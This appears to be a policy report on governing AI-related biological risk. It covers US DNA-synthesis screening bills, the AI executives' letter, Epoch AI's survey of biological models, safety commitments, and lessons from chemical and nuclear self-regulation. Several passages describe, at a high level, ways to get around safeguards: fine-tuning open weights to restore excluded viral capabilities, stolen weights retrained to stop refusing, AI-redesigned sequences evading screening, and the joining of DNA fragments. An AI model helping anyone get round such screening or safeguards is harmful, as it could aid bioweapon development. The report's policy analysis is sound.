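A bill before the U.S. Senate would cover private customers. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 29 January. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States.

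Sellers would have to screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern and check that each customer is legitimate. They would also need a way to share information about suspicious orders without exposing customers' secrets, so that someone could spot a dangerous sequence split across orders to several companies. No seller can do this alone, and rivals are unlikely to set up a shared system by themselves.

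Auditors would test sellers at random intervals by posing as dangerous customers or otherwise trying to get past the checks. A seller that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The Secretary would have to review the rules at least every two years.

The exemptions are narrower than they may sound. A seller could skip customer checks for products that are "clearly non-hazardous", but would still have to screen the sequences. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get a faster review. Both provisions make sense because most orders are harmless and experts should spend their time on the few that are not.

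Companies would advise and the government would make the final decision, which is close to INHR's "analysis and deliberations". The Secretary would draw up the list of dangerous sequences in consultation with other agencies, industry experts, academics and researchers, and would choose whom to consult. However, the exemptions would rest partly on "industry best practices", so the companies' own protocol could influence which sales are exempt from customer checks. Officials would need independent biologists to review the exemptions, because few outsiders would notice a bad one.

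The bill has support from some of the companies it would regulate. The Office of Senator Cotton lists endorsements from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, from Ginkgo Bioworks, and from Aclid, which sells screening software. But an industry that wants one national mandate may oppose other mandates. In 2021 the Maryland Tech Council opposed a state bill to certify DNA sellers, arguing that the issue needed federal regulation. The sponsor's side withdrew that bill, and five years later there is still no federal law.

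A related House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The organization also wants the law to protect the countries where foreign customers are based, whereas the Senate bill does not cover companies that sell only abroad.

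### AI companies ask for rules on DNA sellers

In early June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined the campaign for a mandate by signing *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, organised with the Institute for Progress. They included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Gammack of Ansa and Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist, also signed. James Diggans, another Twist executive, signed as chair of the consortium's board.

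The letter asks Congress to make sellers screen orders, verify customers and keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check. The Senate bill as introduced does not expressly require sellers to keep records. The signatories call the evidence on what AI means for today's biological threats "genuinely mixed", but they expect it to become easier for attackers to get the knowledge they need. Three weeks later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted that warning in a letter to the White House science adviser.

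The letter cites AI's progress as the reason for urgency but proposes no new duties for AI developers. The costs would fall mainly on DNA sellers, machine makers and their customers.

There are good reasons to take the letter at face value. An AI developer cannot prevent the misuse of a rival's model, or of one that anyone can download and alter. A check on DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. The signatories include people who rarely agree about AI, among them Sayash Kapoor, a critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. DNA sellers wanted a mandate too, so the AI companies were not imposing one on an unwilling industry. Josh Wentzel, of the think tank that helped organise the letter, told Mint that the industry itself had called for the rule.

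A sceptic would note that the AI companies endorsed a safeguard, the screening of DNA orders, that other firms would pay for. If Congress made it law, a developer could argue that screening had brought the biological risk under control and that strict tests of its own models were less necessary. But screening cannot stop someone who alters a pathogen without ordering its DNA. IBM's "precision regulation" would similarly have shifted duties to other firms.

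AI may also weaken the screening. Gammack warns that models can redesign a dangerous sequence so it no longer resembles anything in a database. Companies and researchers have jointly found and repaired some weaknesses in screening tools before publishing the details. A developer whose model creates such a problem still has some responsibility for it, and could reasonably help pay for better screening.

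The letter is unlikely to be "a power grab by AI giants to crush competition", a possibility raised in Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* (2026), because a DNA mandate would put no duties on rival AI developers. Established DNA sellers such as Ansa have more to gain over their competitors from such a mandate.

The list of names is also less independent than it looks. It includes two co-founders of Red Queen Bio and one co-founder of Valthos, and both companies have received money from OpenAI. The companies might profit from greater concern about biological threats, though this doesn't make their co-founders wrong about screening.

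Both readings can be true. The letter is fairly strong evidence that compulsory screening is practical, because its signers include companies that already screen, but it is weak evidence that AI companies would accept similar duties. OpenAI's call in September for mandatory national rules is better evidence of that.

A congressional committee considering the bill should also hear from sellers that do not screen and from small sellers that struggle to afford screening. These companies would have to change the most, and they have little reason to sign a public letter explaining why they do not screen.

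## Who should speak for the makers of biological AI models?

Five companies were enough to found the consortium that set a common standard for screening DNA orders. Biological AI models have far more makers, and INHR's fourth recommendation leaves out universities, where most of those who publish their work are based.

### Many makers with small budgets

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, searched academic databases for biological models released since September 2024 and found 1,196. Its paper *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, commissioned by Sentinel Bio, attributes the vast majority of the models to universities, followed by research institutes and then companies. By comparison, the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers.

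The survey probably understates the companies' share, because it relies on published papers and a drug company can use a model for years without publishing a paper about it. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI calls notable, for example because other scientists cite them often. But that group includes general-purpose frontier models, which companies dominate, so it doesn't reliably show who builds models specifically for biology.

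Most biological models are also small. Epoch AI's available estimates of the computation used to train them range from 10^17 operations, about a day's work for one chip, to 10^24, which takes several million dollars' worth of computing. Even the top of that range is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a government that chose its advisers by the size of their training runs would invite hardly anyone who makes a biological model. Computing power may also be a poor guide to the danger of these models, since Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits them more than a shortage of computation.

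Developers have released public code for running about 58% of the models, training data for 46%, and weights for only 23%. Just 3.8% are available only through an interface that the developer controls. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier general-purpose models but only 1.4% of the other models.

Many of those other models may need no safeguards. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tries to identify the ones that do. The researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these have capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated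 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the makers of the 57 tools work in 24 countries and that over 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. The researchers chose the 57 because they were advanced, so the share rated Red does not suggest that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. But a government cannot recall an open tool after its release, and many of the makers are outside its jurisdiction.

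Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a GovAI blog post, argues that self-regulation is less likely to work among makers of biological models than among chatbot makers, because a large and varied set of developers would all have to follow the same norms. Biological models are also harder to test. Red-teaming a chatbot usually means checking whether it will repeat dangerous information that experts already have, but red-teaming a biological model might produce a design for a new virus, and the tester would have to make the virus to find out whether the design works. Halstead therefore wants governments to start by reviewing what developers have already published about their tools. That review would need virologists at least as much as AI engineers.

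### What each group has at stake

Rules could restrict the data that developers train on, require tests of the finished model, or limit its release. The table gives the likely effects on four groups.

| Group | Rules on data | Rules on evaluation | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and non-profit institutes | Harder to obtain and publish some pathogen data | Expert help with biosecurity, but later publication | Most to lose, since other scientists use and cite open models |
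| Drug and biotechnology firms with in-house models | Private data gains value, unless the rules cover it too | Outsiders might see trade secrets | Little to lose |
| Small firms that sell access to a model | Harder to build on public data | High cost for their size, though a pass could reassure customers | Little to lose if they already keep their weights private |
| Frontier developers | May need permission to use specialist data | Already run biological tests, so the added cost is smaller | May gain customers if open rivals face limits |

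The groups conflict most directly over whether to release models openly. Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 RAND report on AI and bioweapons, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug and biotechnology companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data, and that she is more concerned about open ones, including those from academia. She may well be right about the risk, but rules based on her reasoning would put most of the burden on universities and change little for companies with closed models.

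Some of those companies compete with the open models. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, credits much of its latest system's performance to unpublished data and methods, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). Frontier developers have also entered the field. Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio, and in April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to vetted users including Amgen and Moderna. If either company advised a government to limit open biological models, the advice could be sound, but the company could also gain customers from the limits.

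A university that publishes a risky model at least lets the government know that the model exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that keeping a model private may prevent some misuse, but also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the model can do.

Academics also have a stake in the rules. They build careers on publishing early, and a model that others can download attracts more users and citations than one with restricted access. Officials should take this interest in openness into account, even though it is less obviously financial than a company's interest in secrecy.

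Officials also can't reliably decide whom to invite by the kind of organisation that made a model. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes how scientists at the non-profit institute and the chipmaker Nvidia brought together the team behind the genome model Evo 2, with collaborators from several universities and the AI company Goodfire. The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a philanthropic research institute, has acquired EvolutionaryScale, the company that made the protein model ESM3. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey are adapted from earlier ones, including 58 built on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. The makers of such a widely used base model could tell officials a great deal about what it can do, but they may know little about what other teams have added to it.

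Frontier developers already have an industry body that can speak on the subject, the Frontier Model Forum, which published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in July 2026. University laboratories have no obvious equivalent with staff to answer a consultation. The Forum's members are well placed to explain what happens when a general-purpose model operates a biological one, but less well placed to say how a rule would affect a laboratory of six people. Officials who want to know that will have to ask small laboratories directly.

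### The protein designers' promises

Some academics have organised themselves around AI safety. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on the subject, explicitly modelled on Asilomar. The commitments that followed came out in March 2024. More than 170 scientists who lead research teams have signed them, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

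The signatories promised to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities before release, to report research that raises concerns, and to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen orders. They kept openness as the default and, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024), would limit access only when a system presents "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

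The promise about DNA is probably the most useful of these, because it is easy to follow and gives careful sellers some reliable customers. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* records that the commitments also led to a further workshop in January 2025, which produced recommendations for scientists, policy specialists and funders. There is less evidence of progress on evaluation. About 30 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment before release, and about 18 of those were frontier general-purpose models, leaving about a dozen others. The survey covers the whole field, so it does not show that the signatories broke their commitments, but the practice had clearly not spread far beyond the frontier developers.

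The scientists signed the commitments as individuals, not for their institutions, and the organisers did not intend to enforce them, according to GeekWire (2024). Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, though the company said it had consulted outside experts before releasing its protein model AlphaFold. MR Online reports that most signatories came from the United States and Europe. Yet China and the United States together produce most of the models Epoch AI counted.

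*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the commitments "relatively short on concrete actions" but suggests they may "forestall onerous regulations".

### What the Evo developers left out

As a technical safeguard, the developers of Evo, a genome model released in early 2024 and the predecessor of Evo 2, removed viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) from its training data. They then published the model's weights, as academics usually do. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) reports that within weeks other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. These viruses were from a harmless family, but the same method would work with others.

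For Evo 2, the developers again excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. Further training on human viruses later restored some of that ability and made the model better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Excluding data therefore works as long as nobody with access to the weights can easily get the data and train the model on it.

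The decision also bound no other developer. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses and judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That judgment may be correct, but the developers made it about their own model. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model built specifically for virology. Such models can help scientists identify unknown viruses, so using viral data is not in itself careless. But as long as each team decides for itself which viral data is too dangerous to use, the limit across the field is only as strict as the most permissive team's.

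### Mandatory evaluation before release

Three people who worked on Evo also co-wrote *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* five months after the protein designers' commitments. Bloomfield and colleagues call voluntary commitments important but insufficient, because academics face pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to assess the risk. They propose that governments require an independent evaluation of the most advanced biological models before release, and that a US federal agency have the power to impose safety measures.

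The duty would cover two kinds of model, whoever paid for the research:

- models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological data;
- models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity to spread in a pandemic.

The computing threshold in this example would have little effect at present. The largest training run for a biological model in Epoch AI's survey used about a hundredth of that much computing, so the threshold could cover only a general-purpose model with a great deal of biology in its training data. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since withdrawn, set a limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Halstead counted only three known models above even that limit. In practice,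 the criterion about sensitive data would decide most cases. Officials would need to define such data carefully, and developers would have to disclose what they trained on.

Academics would have to contribute much of the knowledge behind the tests. Virologists have spent years judging which experiments might make a pathogen more dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues want evaluators to use that experience to assess whether a model could plausibly make a virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading vaccines. Because making such a virus would be dangerous, evaluators could instead test, for example, whether an AI-controlled laboratory can build a harmless virus without help. They would set the thresholds in advance and start from a presumption of openness. University developers would also have to submit any model in the two categories and wait for the result before publishing.

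Companies would have to give evaluators access to unreleased models and to details of private training data. The proposal explicitly covers private firms, but the duty applies "before release", so a drug company that uses a model only in-house might never have to submit it. Such a model is less likely to reach a terrorist than an open one is, though an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. Lawmakers would need to say whether the duty covers internal use, and these companies have little reason to raise the question.

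### Controls on new data

A later proposal concentrates on data, an approach that has an advantage in a field with so many developers. A rule on models has to reach every laboratory that can train one, while a rule on the most dangerous data mainly has to reach those who produce it. There are likely to be fewer data producers, because measuring how mutations change a virus takes specialised laboratories and staff.

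*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers of control for new sensitive data, with a right of appeal for researchers. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares this with how researchers handle sensitive health records. Most biological data would stay open, and only the narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse would need protection. The controls focus on new data because nobody can take back what is already on the internet.

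The proposal grew out of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, according to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield's *Scaling Laws* (2026). It may have less support than the press coverage implies. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but the paper's abstract mentions only their endorsement of an "entreaty" on preventing certain uses of these AI systems. A scientist can support that aim and still object to a particular set of tiers.

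Virologists would carry most of the burden. They would help decide which measurements belong in which tier, and would have to restrict access to some of their own results that they might have preferred to publish. The right of appeal would protect them from an official who classified too much out of caution. Appeals would need to be fast, because the data that a vaccine designer needs most urgently during an outbreak may be in the strictest tier.

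Companies and academics that develop models could provide evidence on which data affects a model's capabilities. They can train a model with and without a dataset and measure the difference, as the Evo 2 team did with viruses, and officials could use the results to keep the restricted tier narrow. Companies would also have to protect any sensitive data they generate themselves. If the tiers applied only to data that someone intended to share, a firm could generate the same data in its own laboratory and train a model on it without officials knowing, while a university that wanted to publish the data would need permission.

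Governments could also control access to the finished models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which bases access to a biological AI tool on how risky the tool is. Unlike limits on new data, this would cover models already trained on old data. But it depends on developers keeping control of their weights, and many academic developers give theirs away.

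### Objections from open science and from ETC Group

David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design and helped organise the 2024 commitments, would regulate the manufacture of DNA rather than the models. He says in OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons* that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, so synthesis is "the appropriate place to regulate". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a post that DailyAI reproduces, asking governments to control the synthesis machines and "not the AI research itself".

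Both men had an interest in keeping models open, since Baker's institute and LeCun's company published open models, but their argument can be judged on its merits. Openness lets other scientists check a model, find its faults and use it for medicine, and a rule on synthesis would not restrict any of this. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that no country required synthesis screening when they wrote, and that people can get around it by joining short fragments of DNA. The first point is a reason to pass a screening law. The second is a better reason to have some control over models as well, but only over those that could really help design a dangerous virus.

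ETC Group, a campaign organisation that monitors new technologies and corporate power, argues that the biosecurity debate neglects the commercial use of genetic data. Thirty-eight of the models in Epoch AI's survey trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Suppose a health ministry in a poor country shares a new virus's genome there, and a company uses it to train a model and design a profitable vaccine. A biosecurity rule would address whether the model could help make a weapon, but not what the company owed the country.

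The objection resembles Susan Wright's criticism of Asilomar. It also affects whom a government should consult, because AI companies and academic developers both benefit from getting the data free, and neither can speak for the countries and communities that supplied it. The objection does not reduce the weapons risk, and negotiations over payment could delay a safety rule for years, so a government has good reason to settle payment and safety separately. But the two overlap when a government restricts a dataset, because someone must then decide which companies may use it and record what they use it for. Those records could also help the country that supplied the data claim a share of the profit.

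## Do companies keep to the codes they helped to write?

Supporters of involving companies in rule-making often argue that companies comply better with rules they helped to write. This is plausible because a company's engineers can warn officials about requirements that nobody could meet, its staff already understand the rules when they take effect, and its executives would be embarrassed to break their own promise. But a company can also steer the rules toward what it already does, in which case complying with them wouldn't change its behavior.

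None of the available studies of AI, chemicals or nuclear power compares companies that helped to write a rule with companies that did not help but were subject to the same rule, so none isolates the effect of taking part. The studies do show how far companies kept to codes that they or their industry had shaped, and what else might have made them comply. In biotechnology, private firms mostly followed the recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s, even though companies had played little part in writing them.

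### The 2023 promises to the White House

President Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models for biological and other dangers, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights from theft. The most thorough check on these promises comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

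The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the item required. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed about three quarters of the time, and settled the rest with colleagues.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House's list, including biological ones, and only they earned the point for sharing information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

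Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, which matters for biosecurity because someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir gets full marks in the tables and none in the text. Companies scored highest on watermarking, at 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

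These scores measure disclosure, and most of the commitments did not require companies to disclose anything. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its commitment.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed in September. The early group presumably had more influence on the wording, since the later group signed nearly the same text. The difference could therefore mean that companies keep promises better when they help to draft them. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early group's business better. For instance, some later signatories developed few models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

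The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 now cover some of those issues for the largest developers. Five of the 16 companies also made new promises to the White House in the Accord of September 2026.

### The safety frameworks that followed Seoul

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, the kind of plan for severe risks that companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

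Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding and comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 54%. The researchers graded only what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development.

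The immature science of testing excuses some of this, but not weak governance. A company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to put an executive in charge of risk, yet the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit.

Vague promises are easy to keep, which makes compliance hard to judge. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades such promises directly has a lot of room for interpretation. One alternative it describes is to turn each promise into specific controls first, as auditors do in finance. For example, a promise to protect a model's weights might become a rule that only named employees may copy them and that every copy must be logged.

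SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force. A large developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones.

### Anthropic changes its own policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not apply the safeguards required at a capability threshold. Anthropic set the terms itself, so the policy is an extreme case of a company writing its own rules.

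At first, the policy worked much as Anthropic had hoped. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards for some models, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. They included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and Anthropic says the policy led it to develop them.

But on 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

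The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said no developer could meet the strictest safeguards alone. For example, protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

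The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts must review these reports only in certain circumstances.

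In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause would have shown outsiders that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits the risk is too high but defends the release would have less effect. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes it can act only when its rivals do, it should push harder for regulation that binds them all. Anthropic was already doing some of this, since it announced its gift to Public First Action that same month.

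Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the change as they studied it. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The two therefore already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it stated its limits honestly than made a pledge it would not keep. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

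This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic, but it shows why a government should not rely on a policy that the company that wrote it can amend. A pledge to pause matters most when a company wants to release a model and lacks the safeguards. At that point, the company could decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, whether the escape clause applied, and whether to keep the pledge at all. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy that took effect in April and May 2026. It publishes each version, so outsiders can see what it has removed, but they cannot stop it from making the changes.

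### Chemical companies without outside inspectors

The American chemical industry wrote its own code after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that the association had never expelled one for falling short.

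King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much each facility would normally emit, given its size and line of business, and compared that with what it reported. They counted a firm as improving if its emissions fell relative to this estimate from one year to the next.

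In the main comparison, members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. They are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

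Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good name. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than they had before. Members may, however, have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme also covered matters that King and Lenox did not measure, such as worker safety.

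Members did benefit financially. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes another study by King, which found that an accident at one chemical company did much less damage to the share prices of others after Responsible Care began. The programme apparently reassured investors, although members were not improving any faster. King worries that regulators could make the same mistake.

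### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators set up a much stricter scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) describes how the institute worked when 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites.

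Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing and two weeks on site, where they examined maintenance and training and watched operators handle simulated problems. The institute then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

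Once a year, the institute's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant the site had to shut down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The institute kept its grades from the public but told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because an operator that ignored its peers would have to face it.

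Operators also had a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Devanney, a blogger critical of the regulator, writes that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, made the plants "the effective insurers of each other". An operator with an excellent record could therefore have to help pay for an accident at a badly run plant. Devanney adds that a plant outside the institute could hardly have got insurance, which made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. Both explanations may be right, since shared liability gave operators a reason to inspect each other and the regulator made it risky to ignore the inspectors.

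The evidence that the institute worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. The institute inspected every plant, so nobody could compare members with non-members, and the accident had also led to calls for stricter government regulation. But electric utilities did much worse at regulating themselves when they had no government regulator to back up their efforts. They opposed government rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The institute's success was therefore probably due more to its powers and incentives than to the companies' character.

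### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Effective schemes tend to combine outside pressure with impartial checks, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* The chemical and nuclear cases also suggest that duties need to be measurable and that companies need to face consequences for leaving a scheme.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Frontier developers | Makers of biological AI models |
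|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable duties | Practices to adopt, but no targets | A grade for every site | Partly: developers largely set their own thresholds | Very few |
| Outside inspection | None required | Peer inspectors, backed by a regulator | Generally required by the EU's Code, with exceptions; by agreement in Britain | Rare |
| Penalty for leaving | Loss of membership in the association | Great difficulty getting insurance | None under the White House Accord; in the EU, the AI Act still applies | None |

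Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, so inspecting them all is practical, but they compete much harder. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so one could let another's engineer inspect its reactor without giving away much. An Anthropic employee who inspected OpenAI's unreleased models would learn valuable secrets, and if the companies jointly delayed a poor performer's launch, they would risk an antitrust suit. The chemical association faced a similar legal limit on penalising its members. Frontier developers therefore need inspectors from outside the industry, such as Britain's AISI or independent biosecurity testers.

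Developers also do not share liability as nuclear operators did. They share a reputation to some extent, since an alarming incident at one company makes stricter rules more likely for all of them. The chemical companies shared a reputation too, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect it by changing public perceptions without fixing the problem. A law could make developers insure each other against a biological disaster, but a pandemic could cost more than they could pay together, and investigators might never establish which model had helped the attacker.

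The EU comes closest to having a regulator like the one behind the nuclear institute, because the AI Act still binds a provider that leaves the Code. But the threat of enforcement will weaken if the Commission never uses its new powers. Enforcement alone also cannot solve the problem of developers setting their own thresholds, since a developer that sets them too high can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

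None of the conditions holds for makers of biological models as a group. There are too many makers to inspect one by one, and the protein designers' commitments include no means of enforcement. A team that has already published its model's weights has little to lose by leaving a scheme.

Research funding is the most realistic source of pressure, and it also gave the recombinant DNA guidelines their force. A funder could require a risk assessment before the release of any model with capabilities of concern, have independent biologists check a sample of the assessments, and withhold money from institutions that ignored the rule. This would not reach companies that take no public money, though they are also less likely to publish their models.

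## How could a government organise the deliberations?

A government that wants companies' evidence without giving them control can choose from several procedures, which differ mainly in who drafts the rules and who makes the final decision.

| Procedure | Who is invited | Who drafts | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Anyone | The agency | The agency, subject to review by a court | The proposed rule, the comments and the agency's reasons |
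| Advisory committee | Members chosen by the agency | The committee writes advice, and the agency writes the rule | The agency | The advice and, in the United States, most meetings |
| Independent chairs, as for the EU's Code | Anyone who registers, with extra meetings for developers | Outside experts | The Commission assesses the text, and each company decides whether to sign | Each draft |
| Negotiated rulemaking | Up to about 25 members, including the agency | The whole committee | The agency, after notice and comment | The meetings and the proposed rule |
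| Licensed private regulators | Each regulator chooses | Each regulator | The regulator certifies companies, and the government licenses the regulator | The regulator's standards |

Notice and comment leaves the best record and allows laboratories that the government overlooked to take part. But it starts too late to influence the first draft, and it is a poor way to get developers to disclose bad test results.

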